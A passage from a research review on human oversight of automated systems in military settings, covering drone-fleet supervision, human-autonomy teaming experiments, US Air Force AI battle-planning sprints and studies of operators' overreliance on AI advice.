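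Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a similar problem in experiments by Dunlap with four, six and eight combat drones. Operators got used to "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and with more automation they attacked more things that weren't targets.

Operators have little time for checking. Suppose each vehicle needs a decision every two minutes and the operator has no other work.

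| Vehicles | Decisions per minute | Time for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 30 seconds |
| 8 | 4 | 15 seconds |
| 12 | 6 | 10 seconds |
| 100 | 50 | 1.2 seconds |

In the University of Western Australia's vehicle task, correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average, and participants with no other task still failed to reject more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations. An operator with a dozen vehicles would have slightly less time than that, even before losing seconds to switching between vehicles. With 100 vehicles, the operator could not check each decision separately and would have to approve them in groups or let the machines decide.

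Real crews have faced similar limits. In the Iraq war, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, the crews had confusing displays, too little training, and about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision. This arrangement would still have met a policy requiring a human on the loop.

The rate of decisions varies between missions, so a number of vehicles that is safe in one mission may be far too many in another. A model by Miller, summarised in the Army review, put overload at 13 drones for an operator whose only job was to authorise weapons, given the number of targets Miller expected. The limit would presumably be lower with twice as many targets. Reducing the number of vehicles isn't a complete solution, because a quiet mission can also harm attention. In *Assessing the Impact of Low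 Workload in Supervisory Control of Networked Unmanned Vehicles*, Hart (2010) tested experimentally how operators cope with long periods when an automated planner leaves them little to do.

Some errors never produce a request for a decision. Chadwick, whose work the Army review also covers, had participants supervise one, two or four ground robots. Sometimes a robot worked perfectly but did the wrong thing for the situation, such as following a poor route. It couldn't detect the mistake, so it didn't request help. Participants' limited attention showed most when they had to find and correct these errors. A robot like this would seem to have a long neglect time, since it keeps operating without requesting help.

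A better measure would include the consequences of mistakes. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a model that partly does this by counting missed targets and delays as well as fuel. It predicted that two to four combat drones would be best and that performance would fall sharply beyond about five. But counting missed targets doesn't measure how often targets are wrongly approved, which is the mistake a person in the loop is there to prevent.

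Researchers could measure how fleet size affects error detection by planting the same errors in missions with two, four, eight and twelve vehicles and recording how many the operator catches in each. They would also need to keep the number of decisions per vehicle constant. In the 2002 experiment by Ruff and colleagues, operators with 95 percent reliable automation took extra time to double-check its proposals before approving them, which raised their workload. A larger fleet would leave them less time for these checks.

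## Does it help to treat the machine as a teammate?

Giving a machine its own role in a mission can raise a crew's output and reduce the operator's workload. But there is little evidence that treating the machine as a teammate helps people catch its mistakes, and one experiment suggests that they catch fewer when it acts more independently.

### What makes a machine a teammate?

According to the review *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, an autonomous teammate takes on its own tasks and works interdependently with people towards a shared goal. For example, when a program flies a drone and a photographer works the camera, the program has its own role, and neither can get a photograph without the other. The program also behaves like a teammate if it warns the photographer, without being asked, that the drone is too high for the current camera setting, and if it slows down when the photographer falls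 behind.

Researchers can test each of these features by comparing the program with a version that lacks it. They can also test the effect of the word "teammate" by describing the same machine in different ways.

Tsamados and colleagues define "teaming" more strictly, reserving the word for cases where people and machines change roles as the work goes on. They complain that others apply it to machines that can't learn or adapt. Many teaming experiments wouldn't meet this definition because the machine does the same job throughout.

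### A hidden person in place of the machine

It takes years to build a machine that can hold a conversation and adapt to a crew, so researchers often use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the machine. Participants might type messages to an "autonomous pilot" while a trained experimenter in another room replies from a script limited to what the planned machine could do. To test a more talkative pilot, or one that fails at a bad moment, the researchers only have to change the script.

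Cooke, a psychologist who studies drone crews, has argued that having a hidden person play the machine lets developers build the real one around the team's needs. But the hidden person may understand misspelt or vague messages that a real machine would not, which would make teaming look easier than it is.

Researchers can also use a hidden person to test the effect of the label. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes an experiment with 20 three-person crews who flew a simulated drone. Every pilot was an ordinary participant in a separate room. The researchers told half the crews that their pilot was a computer and the other half that it was a person working elsewhere.

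The two groups had almost the same average score, 256 and 259 out of 1,000. Crews who thought the pilot was a computer made more suggestions to one another (696 compared with 511), which Cooke and colleagues interpret as wanting to control the automation. But the overall difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). The effect on opinions was clearer. Those who thought the pilot was a computer rated it a better team member and were keener to work with it again.

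This suggests that people may think more highly of a teammate just because they believe it is a machine. However, 90 percent of the people told that the pilot was a computer said afterwards that they had suspected it was a human. The question may have given them the idea, since it asked whether they had suspected this "at any time", but the researchers can't tell how many had believed what they were told.

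*What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* describes a similar deception with 46 all-human teams. In interviews, people who thought they had worked with autonomous agents described the teamwork differently from those who knew their teammates were human.

### A synthetic pilot in a crew of three

Cooke and colleagues then tested a real program as the pilot. The US Air Force Research Laboratory had built it on ACT-R, a computer model of how people remember, perceive and act. The program had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It could fly the simulated drone and exchange typed messages with the crew.

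Each crew had to photograph 11 or 12 targets in a 40-minute mission. For each target:

1. the navigator tells the pilot about the target and any limits on speed and height;
2. the pilot and photographer agree on a speed and height that suit the camera;
3. the photographer tells the others whether the picture is good.

Thirty crews, divided into three groups, flew five missions each in a single day. One group had the synthetic pilot, another had a human beginner, and the third had an experimenter playing an expert pilot, who followed a script to ask for information and pass it on at the right time. McNeese, Demir and colleagues later published the comparison in a journal article, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018).

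| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Beginner pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates sent within the crew | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The team scores of the mixed crews and the beginner crews did not differ significantly. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the synthetic pilot did about as well as an all-human team in normal conditions. But the mixed crews were less efficient at each target, and their team scores were lower on the last mission than on the first. With about ten crews in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a real difference in team scores.

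The synthetic pilot had averaged 889 in 120 test runs with simple software partners, well above the human beginners, but it scored 608 with human partners. This suggests that a machine can do its own job well and still be a poor teammate. Technical faults may explain part of the drop, because in four missions the program stopped responding even to clear, well-timed messages. Its scores also varied about three times as much as the beginners' scores, so a few very bad missions may have pulled down the average.

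The crew also had to adapt to the machine. The program couldn't process the full range of ordinary typed English, so the researchers gave participants a template for their messages. A current language model would probably handle loosely worded messages better, but it would still have to learn when a photographer needs to know the drone's height.

### What did communication explain?

Good crews learn to send information before anyone asks for it. In the beginner crews, questions about what the others were doing fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the last. In the mixed crews, they stayed about the same, at 5.5 in the first mission and 5.8 in the last. The mixed crews also sent the fewest status updates and repeated their requests most often.

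Cooke and colleagues conclude that the mixed crews asked for information more often than they volunteered it. The counts only partly support this, because these crews also asked fewer questions than the other crews. A simpler reading is that the mixed crews communicated little and didn't get better at it.

More messages wouldn't necessarily have helped. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, argues that the number of messages doesn't show that a team is thinking together. The information has to be relevant, and someone has to use it to change the team's plan or its understanding of the situation. Timing matters too, and in an earlier experiment by Cooke and colleagues, typed messages went unopened for an average of 10.5 seconds, and crews with shorter delays scored higher.

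The crews with an expert pilot provide the strongest evidence that communication helps. Their team score was 60 percent higher than that of the beginner crews, and they were much more likely to deal successfully with surprises such as a new target. But the expert also flew the drone better, so we can't attribute the whole difference to communication. And because the expert was a person, the result shows only what a very good synthetic teammate might achieve.

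### Dividing the work with an autonomous partner

The synthetic pilot experiment compares a machine with a person in the same job. To find out whether a machine works better as a teammate than as a tool, researchers need to keep the machine the same and change how it works with the operator.

A 2019 experiment did this in a simulated base-defence mission, with a control station for several vehicles, similar to IMPACT. Some of the 24 participants had a human partner and others had an autonomous one. The participants worked under two arrangements. In one, the participant directed the partner, as in supervisory control. In the other, each had their own role.

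Crews with separate roles did better on every measure of team performance, and their operators reported a lower workload. Performance was about the same with human and machine partners, although people communicated more with human partners and rated them higher for trust and reliability.

This is good evidence for giving the machine its own role, at least in this mission. Operators who don't have to assign every job have more time for their own, so the benefit may come simply from a better division of labour, whether or not they think of the machine as a colleague. Performance could also have improved even if operators lost track of what the machine was doing.

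Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, looked at how much a group of machine teammates should decide. Participants worked with four simulated drones that searched for soldiers along possible convoy routes. Each person completed a five-minute mission at each of four levels of autonomy:

- **Manual:** the drones photographed possible targets, and the participant labelled each one as friendly, enemy or neutral.
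- **Advice:** the drones also suggested a label.
- **Consent:** the drones filled in the label, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the drones labelled the targets by themselves, and the participant could correct them afterwards.

At the end of each mission, the participant chose a route without enemies for the convoy. The results below are for 41 people.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
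|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84% | 85% | 89% | 89% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 61 | 54 | 53 |
| People who chose the wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants identified more targets correctly, with less workload and stress, when the drones filled in the labels. But as autonomy increased, more participants failed to correct the drones' wrong labels, and this failure was most common in the veto condition. The drones missed two of 26 targets and mislabelled another two, so alone they would have got about 85 percent right. Participants in the veto condition scored only about four percentage points higher than that.

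Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the four levels (p = 0.26). Participants' trust may have been well calibrated, because the drones were about 92 percent reliable throughout at finding targets and, when they labelled them, at labelling them. Participants took more photographs of their own in the advice and consent conditions, which the researchers treated as a sign of distrust. It could also mean that participants had time to look for targets the drones had missed, which was part of their job.

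The trust result is also weaker because the researchers removed six people as outliers, based on their trust ratings or the number of photographs they took. Excluding extreme trust scores could hide real differences in trust.

The researchers called the drones teammates in all four conditions, so the experiment can't show whether the label had any effect. It does show that a more independent machine can improve the overall result while operators give its errors less attention.

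### How can researchers measure trust in a whole team?

In larger crews, people have to trust one another as well as the machine. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, tried several ways to measure this trust in the US Army's simulator for Wingman, an armed robotic ground vehicle that soldiers control from a second vehicle. Twenty-eight cadets worked in pairs, with one responsible for the robot's movement and the other for its weapon. A retired Army master gunner played their commander.

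Each pair engaged ten targets on a virtual gunnery range. Targets stayed visible for 100 seconds in one exercise and 50 seconds in the other. The Army's standard for crewed vehicles is 50 seconds. The researchers recorded gunnery scores, questionnaire answers, speech, facial expressions, heart activity and sweating.

These measures captured different parts of the team's behaviour, and Schaefer and colleagues conclude that neither performance scores nor questionnaires are enough to describe trust in a team. Their warning is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a heart monitor or a camera can measure trust, since stress also affects heart rate.

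The researchers also found no validated questionnaire for cohesion, the bond between team members, that covered teams with autonomous machines. The commander did most of the talking, which ruled out methods that look for patterns in natural conversation. The researchers instead compared how long crews took to fire at each target and to hit it. They describe the work as exploratory. It included only 14 pairs and no crew without the robot, so it can't show whether teaming helped.

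### The dispute over "teaming"

Tsamados and colleagues argue for teaming with AI systems built on large general-purpose models. In their view, a supervisor mainly steps in when something goes wrong, while a teammate helps shape the system's work throughout. These systems need frequent instructions and checking, so a person who watches from a distance would struggle to control them.

They say that such a team needs:

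- a shared understanding of the task and of what each member can do;
- clear communication, including warnings about faults and uncertainty;
- commitment to agreed actions, so that unexpected behaviour stands out;
- conventions that develop as the team works together.

The drone-crew experiments support the teammate idea as far as communication goes. Crews did better when the pilot passed on information at the right time, and the synthetic pilot did worse with human crewmates than with software ones.

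The experiments provide much less evidence about control. Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that research on teaming has mostly concerned performance, and better coordination doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a wrong target. They also suggest that an experienced team would be less likely to trust its machines too much. One-day experiments can't test this, and the complacency research gives reason to doubt it, since people paid less attention to a machine as they got used to its steady performance.

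Critics worry that friendly words can hide who is responsible. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticize the phrase "human in the loop" for this reason. They compare its careless use to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how much it does for the environment. A seller can say a human is in the loop without explaining what that person sees, when they can step in, or whether it makes any difference.

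Wilson and colleagues warn only in passing that the word "collaboration" may make machines seem human, but their argument also applies to "teammate". Suppose a machine labels a civilian truck as hostile and the operator approves the attack two seconds later. Saying that "the team" made the decision hides that the operator had no time to check. It also helps the commander who set the pace and the company that built the machine avoid blame.

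An experiment can show whether the operator had a fair chance to prevent the mistake. If most operators with the same screen and the same two seconds to decide approve the attack, it makes little sense to blame one of them for carelessness. An experiment can't settle who should be responsible, which is a legal and moral question.

Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. The losses were largest in decision tasks, and when the AI was better than the person, adding the person tended to lower performance. This is a strong reason not to assume that a human-machine team will do better than its members. It applies less directly to the drone crews, where each member does a different job and none does the whole mission alone.

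The evidence is mixed on whether thinking of a machine as a teammate makes people trust it too much. People liked a pilot more when they thought it was a computer. But participants in the base-defence experiment trusted a human partner more than an autonomous one, even though both kinds of crew performed equally well.

### Trust that is good enough for the task

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that teams aim for enough trust to do the task, instead of as much trust as possible. They call this "satisficing" trust. A rescue team might need only a little trust to let a robot map an empty building, but much more to let it choose which room to search first for survivors.

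If trust is too low for the task, the robot could explain its decisions or the team could try to repair trust after a mistake. The team could also take more control of the robot so that it needs to trust the robot less. If trust is too high for what the robot can do, the system should lower it.

This is a more useful goal than making people trust their machine teammates, because sometimes they should trust them less. But the proposal depends on measuring trust during a mission, through signs such as eye movements or how closely a person and a robot move in step. In earlier experiments, trust has been only weakly linked to where operators look, and trust ratings have not consistently predicted who will miss a failure. A system that misread an operator's trust might encourage someone who was already too trusting to trust the machine even more.

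Webb and Hunt would leave value judgements to people. For example, if a robot is watching a target building and a civilian nearby needs help to escape, the robot should pass the decision to a human teammate. The team would agree on such rules before the mission, along with who is responsible for what the robot does. This makes responsibility clearer than just calling the robot a teammate, but the robot can pass on a moral choice only if it recognises one. If it doesn't detect the civilian, it will carry on watching the building, and its teammates may never know there was a decision to make.

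## What have trials of AI planning tools with military crews shown?

In recent US Air Force trials, AI planning tools produced many more plans than military crews did, and much faster. The Air Force has not published how many of the tools' bad plans the crews accepted, so it is unclear whether crews catch them. A controlled experiment by the Air Force's laboratory suggests that people rely heavily on an AI adviser even when it is wrong.

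### How the sprints work

The Air Force calls these trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each lasts two weeks and takes place at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre, solve simulated problems with and without new software. Companies and a team of military programmers write the software, watch the battle managers use it, and change it between runs.

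DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) explains that the Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions. Each of the first three DASH sprints covered one. The organisers use the results to write requirements for software that the Air Force might buy, which doesn't require every laboratory control. But officials also present the results as evidence that human-machine teams make better decisions, and supporting that claim requires controls.

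### April 2025: which actions are possible?

In the first sprint, the software had to work out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable for each object in a simulated battle, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Four companies and one military team took part, along with US and Canadian battle managers. The battle managers played one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software.

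*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force public affairs article, reports that battle managers' average decision time fell to a seventh with the software. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as the people alone, with about as many errors. The battle managers had more practice by the time they used the software, which would have made them faster anyway, but practice alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain.

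One tool, a commercial speech-recognition program, was meant to transcribe the crews' spoken messages for the other software, but it got 17.5 percent of the words wrong and nobody used the transcripts. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fight's On!* (2025) describes how the laboratory trained a replacement on more than ten hours of artificial speech that imitated these messages. The error rate fell to 6 percent, and the companies used the new program in the next sprint.

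Even with a word error rate of 6 percent, a 12-word message has about a 52 percent chance of containing at least one error, if errors are independent (1 − 0.94¹²). Many such errors are harmless, but a wrong bearing could put an aircraft in the wrong place, and a battle manager who checked only the finished plan might not notice.

### July 2025: which weapon should attack the target?

In the second sprint, six companies and a military team wrote software to choose the best available weapon for a target. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs the sprints, described the results to reporters. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, and the software wrote ten in about eight seconds.

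The US Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) published the official figures in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people did without it. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

Claude's figures imply that the software produced a set of plans 120 times faster, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the software's recommendations came 16 times faster. The two officers may have measured different things.

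Some of the AI-generated plans wouldn't have worked. Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software might, for example, choose an infrared-guided weapon without considering that the weather was cloudy. An error like this is hard to spot because the weapon, aircraft and target may all look right.

Officials said that the software made errors at about the same rate as people, but they gave no figure for the people. They said one company's recommendations were about 70 percent valid and that a single fix would have raised this to more than 90 percent. At least two thirds of that tool's errors (20 of the 30 percentage points) must therefore have had the same cause. Programmers can remove many errors at once by fixing such a flaw, but an operator who doesn't know about it may encounter it repeatedly.

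### September 2025: can the software write a whole plan?

In the third sprint, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to write complete courses of action, such as a long-range attack with supporting aircraft or a move to new bases after the old ones were damaged. Six companies and a military team again supplied the software.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that 48 percent of these were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action met the same standard.

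Neither Henley's account nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) names the people who rated the plans or gives their criteria. Breaking Defense says only that "the Air Force evaluated" them. It isn't clear whether the raters knew which plans came from software, or whether two raters would have agreed. The Air Force also hasn't said how many plans they rated, so 97 percent could mean one bad plan in 33 or 30 in 1,000.

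The comparison favoured the software in several ways, as Ohlund explained to Breaking Defense:

- The 97 percent belongs to the best tool, while the 48 percent describes people's plans in general.
- The company behind that tool had cleaned up all the data and translated the written briefing into a form its software could use.
- The people had about 20 pages to read beforehand, and often forgot or misremembered details under pressure.
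- The problems involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare, which most of the participants had little training in. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training.

These are good reasons not to treat 48 percent as the normal standard of military planning. The result still has some value, since real crews also face unfamiliar problems, and software that stores every missile's range would help them. But Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

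The organisers said they saw no "hallucinations", meaning false or irrelevant output. They also acknowledged that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff announced events such as an airfield closure themselves. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools had solved problems like the infrared weapon in cloud.

The 97 percent figure also describes the software's plans before anyone had chosen one. To judge oversight, we would need to know what crews did with the other 3 percent. People who struggle to write a good plan may still recognise one, but the sprint's published results don't show whether they can.

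### May and July 2026: joining the tools together

In May 2026, the Air Force held a larger event called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. It joined the three earlier jobs into one sequence. The first program suggested actions against a target, the second matched weapons to those actions, and the third added the support each attack would need. Six companies and a military team took part. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), each simulation used three programs written by different teams. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the programs.

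Errors can accumulate when programs run in sequence. If each of the three programs were right 90 percent of the time and a mistake in any of them ruined the plan, only 73 percent of the plans would be sound (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The operator might also have to check all three programs to find the mistake. The Air Force hasn't published error rates for MASH, so there is no way to tell whether errors accumulated this way.

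The main published figure comes from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), he recalls that a week earlier the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, but with the software it could finish five or six in that time. The week of practice probably helped too. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends matched the previous sprints, but the analysis was not finished.

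The operators in MASH used the software and also acted as "expert evaluators", looking for its faults while the programmers sat behind them. This is a sensible way to improve software. But people whose job is to find faults will probably find more of them than a crew with a battle to run, so the operators' success wouldn't show how well ordinary users catch errors.

A Space Force officer led the crew in the next sprint, in July 2026. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software measured runs with and without the companies' tools and immediately showed the results to crews and programmers. Henley gives no speeds or error rates. Ohlund said the sprints were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, but will make it even more important to explain how raters score the plans.

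### Can anyone review 6,000 solutions an hour?

The 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in the second sprint average 300 per problem. A person who looked at all 6,000 within the hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. At 11 seconds each, the average time for a correct decision in the University of Western Australia's vehicle task, the review would take more than 18 hours.

Operators don't have to read every solution, because the software can rank them. The time available then depends on how far down the list they look.

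| Solutions reviewed per problem | Total in the hour | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6,000 | 0.6 seconds |
| 10 | 200 | 18 seconds |
| 3 | 60 | 1 minute |
| 1 | 20 | 3 minutes |

A minute may be enough to check a choice of weapon, but an operator who reads only the top three solutions is relying on the software's ranking as well as the solutions themselves. If the software ranks the best solution 40th, the operator will never see it. The top three may also share a flaw. A program that doesn't account for cloud could recommend an infrared weapon in all three, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem.

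The reports also use "on the loop" in a confusing way. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a human in the loop as someone who helps to develop the decision, and a human on the loop as someone who makes "some final decisions" while the computer makes, ranks and sequences all the recommendations. Under the usual policy definition, the second person would still be in the loop, because the machine can't act without approval. A crew could therefore move from writing plans to picking from a list without changing its formal authority.

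### What would a laboratory have measured?

Unlike most laboratory experiments, the sprints had military crews, realistic time pressure and problems involving several kinds of forces. The table compares their published results with those of the 2024 vehicle experiment, which used students and a much simpler task.

| | Vehicle experiment | Air Force sprints |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 131 | Not published |
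| Comparison without advice | Short practice session | Yes, crews without the software |
| Same software throughout | Yes | No, programmers kept changing it |
| Errors planted in advance | 50 in 200 missions | None reported |
| How researchers knew the right answer | Rules set in advance | Ratings by unnamed people, at least in the third sprint |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | About 27 to 28 percent | Not published |

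The gap in the last row is the most serious. An operator who accepted every plan from the best tool in the third sprint would have a 97 percent success rate without providing any oversight.

The Air Force has also said little about workload and trust. The 711th Human Performance Wing, its main unit for research on how people work with machines, collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in the second sprint. The Department of War's account says the findings confirmed AI could speed up decisions "while keeping humans at the center of the process", but gives no workload scores. A photograph in *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026) shows specialists analysing workload data during the July 2026 sprint. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part in that sprint, said a well-designed team could free up an operator's mental resources, but she also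 gave no figures.

*Fight's On!*, the wing's own magazine, gives exact error rates for speech recognition but no workload or trust scores from the sprints. The evidence on trust is mostly what participants said. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen was sceptical on arriving at the third sprint but came to trust the software after seeing that some of its plans were "about 80% solutions". Nguyen described them as a starting point, which suggests well-calibrated trust, but one person's opinion can't show how the crews behaved.

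### Controlled experiments with AI advisers

Few controlled experiments have tested advice from language models in military tasks. The most relevant one comes from the same wing that studied the sprints. Jordan Haggit describes it in *Fight's On!* as the first in a series on how people use large language models in intelligence analysis.

Participants read a short briefing on the mission and on normal activity in the area. They then had limited time to search raw intelligence for an anomaly. If they found one, they had to decide whether it was serious enough to report to their commander or they should keep watching. The AI indicated whether there was an anomaly and whether it was critical.

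The researchers used six kinds of trial:

| What was there | What the AI did | Was the AI right? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious anomaly | Found it and recommended reporting it | Yes |
| Serious anomaly | Found it but recommended no report | No |
| Minor anomaly | Found it but urged a report | No |
| Minor anomaly | Found it and recommended no report | Yes |
| Real anomaly | Missed it | No |
| No anomaly | Found nothing | Yes |

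The AI was right about whether an anomaly was present in about 83 percent of trials, which matches five of the six kinds. It gave the correct interpretation in only 50 percent. The researchers warned participants that the AI made mistakes and told them to check its advice, but didn't tell them during the task whether the advice had been right.

Each participant was in one of four groups. The first had no AI. The second could see the AI's advice throughout. The third could also see advice throughout, but with the opposite interpretation, so if the second group's advice was that an anomaly was harmless, the third group's was that it was critical. The fourth saw the advice only after going through the evidence.

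People did better with the AI than without it when its advice was right, but much worse when it was wrong. The third group makes this result more convincing because it let the researchers compare good and bad advice about the same evidence. Without that group, the AI might have been wrong on the harder problems, and their difficulty could have explained the worse performance.

Whether people saw the advice at the start or at the end made no difference. This weakens the case for a common proposal to have operators study the evidence before they see the machine's recommendation. It doesn't rule out a stricter version in which they must also commit to an answer first. *What is Human in Judgment?* used that approach for aircraft identification. Participants gave an answer, saw advice, and then kept or changed their answer, which lets researchers count how often advice turns a right answer into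 a wrong one.

Haggit's results are preliminary, and the magazine article doesn't include the number of participants or whether they were trained analysts. The adviser was also less accurate than anyone would want in practice, interpreting the evidence correctly only half the time. Participants had no feedback to show them this, so they may have relied on it heavily partly because they reasonably assumed the researchers had given them something useful. Even so, a warning and an instruction to check weren't enough to prevent overreliance.

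The same magazine describes a study by five Air Force Academy cadets, in which people invented military equipment alone or in pairs, with or without ChatGPT. Experts judged the ideas developed with ChatGPT more original but harder to put into practice. The magazine recommends using AI to produce options and people to narrow them down, which is how the sprints work. Haggit's experiment suggests that the narrowing down may be the weak point of this approach.

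Explanations might help. Some programs in the second sprint gave reasons for their rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that this made battle managers more confident. But confidence is useful only if it rises more for good plans than for bad ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of this outside the military. Each participant answered eight questions with a language model's help, one for each combination of a right or wrong model answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. The Air Force could run a similar test with battle plans.

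### Does human review add value or only delay?

Frank Kendall, secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, argues in Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, the AI should decide. AI doesn't get tired or frightened, and he would require it to be better than people at their best. He also described riding in an F-16 that AI flew as skillfully as an experienced pilot.

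Operators can also do harm by interfering. The War Zone describes a test in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant for fear that it would be dangerous. In some fights, operators have little time to review anything. The Cipher Brief's *The limits of human oversight at machine speed* (2026) says that human decisions on AI findings work well enough for routine cyber defence, but notes that attackers took about a year to exploit a newly disclosed weakness in 2021 and less than a day by 2026.

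Claude expects to need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to check that plans are viable and to make the decision. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commands US special operations forces, accepts that AI could determine targets but insists that humans must be sure it will "deliver violence only where we intend it" (Toropin, 2026, *Special operations commander says while AI could determine targets*). The two officers give different reasons for human oversight. If software stopped making mistakes, humans would no longer need to check that plans are viable, but someone would still have to decide the purpose of the violence.

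How well AI works also depends on the task. In *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026), Paul Damchik, an adviser on Army intelligence, praises AI for recognising targets but says that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". Success is also easier to measure in flying an F-16 than in choosing whom to attack, so Kendall's flight is weak evidence that AI can make that choice well.

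Whether review improves a plan can be estimated. Suppose an operator starts at the top of a ranked list and takes the first plan that seems sound. If v is the share of the software's plans that are viable, and H and F are again the shares of good and bad advice that the operator accepts, then

share of chosen plans that are viable = vH ÷ [vH + (1 − v)F]

The table applies this to two tools from the sprints, using acceptance rates from two student experiments. In the vehicle task with the fuller display, H was 0.91 and F was 0.27. In the ship-steering task, H was 0.75 and F was 0.57.

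| Viable without review | Reviewer like the vehicle-task students | Reviewer like the ship-steering students |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 89% | 75% |
| 97% | 99% | 98% |

Review helps in every case, even though the ship-steering students did worse than their aid would have done alone. The students had only two choices, so rejecting good advice meant making a mistake. With a long list of plans, an operator who rejects a good one moves on to the next, which is probably good too. This advantage of planning tools is missing from the argument about delay.

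The estimate assumes the plans' flaws are unrelated, which was not true of the tool with the single fix. If every plan on the list has the same flaw, an operator who misses it once will probably miss it again, and one who notices it will have no good plan to choose. The formula also doesn't include review time.

For planning, the time a person spends checking the software's work may not matter much. If software writes a plan in one minute and a person checks it for five, the crew finishes in six minutes instead of the 19 it took by hand. Removing the check would save another five minutes. Five minutes is far too long when a missile is incoming, so the case for acting without review is much stronger there.

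Kendall also suggests using simulations to find out which human interventions are necessary. The sprints could do this by recording each plan that a crew rejects or changes, then having raters score the original and the crew's choice without knowing which is which. If crews mostly replaced good plans with worse ones, that would support Kendall's argument, but if they mostly caught bad plans, that would support keeping the review.

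## Do simulator results hold for trained operators and real systems?

Simulator experiments are a fair guide to the kinds of mistakes people make with automation, since trained operators also accept wrong advice and miss failures. But the experiments don't reliably show how often a trained crew would make these mistakes. Few researchers have measured how many errors operators catch with real equipment, and real machines may fail much less often, or more often, than laboratory ones.

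### Are students too different from trained operators?

Most participants are students who have never tracked a ship or directed a drone. A trained operator knows what a normal situation looks like and might notice sooner that a recommendation makes no sense.

Loft and colleagues found one clear difference between students and expert submariners in how they responded to greater uncertainty about the positions of contacts. Students in the track-management simulator reported more workload, and their situation awareness and performance got moderately worse. Uncertainty had no effect on situation awareness or the accuracy of the tactical picture among experts using a real combat system, so a designer who had only the student results would have expected too much harm.

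The experts also used different equipment, so their experience may not be the only reason they coped better. The experiments show that a result found with students can fail to hold for experts. But both varied how uncertain the contacts were, not how good a machine's advice was, so they don't show whether experts are better at rejecting wrong advice.

The closest evidence on wrong advice comes from the 36 military personnel who searched sonar images for undersea threats. They accepted 21 to 27 percent of their aid's false cues, while students in the vehicle task accepted 27 to 28 percent of wrong recommendations. The tasks are too different to compare these rates meaningfully, but trained people clearly still accepted some wrong advice. In their review of complacency, Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that experts are susceptible. A better test would give students and serving operators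 the same display and the same wrong recommendations.

### Do short training and small stakes distort the results?

Participants in the vehicle task start after a briefing and a short practice session, whereas military operators may train for months. More experience could improve or worsen the results. Practice made vehicle-task participants better at telling good advice from bad, but not clearly better at rejecting bad advice. In the complacency experiments, after about 20 minutes, people whose machine had constant reliability were catching far fewer of its failures than people whose machine varied in reliability, so experience with a working machine does not replace training on how it fails.

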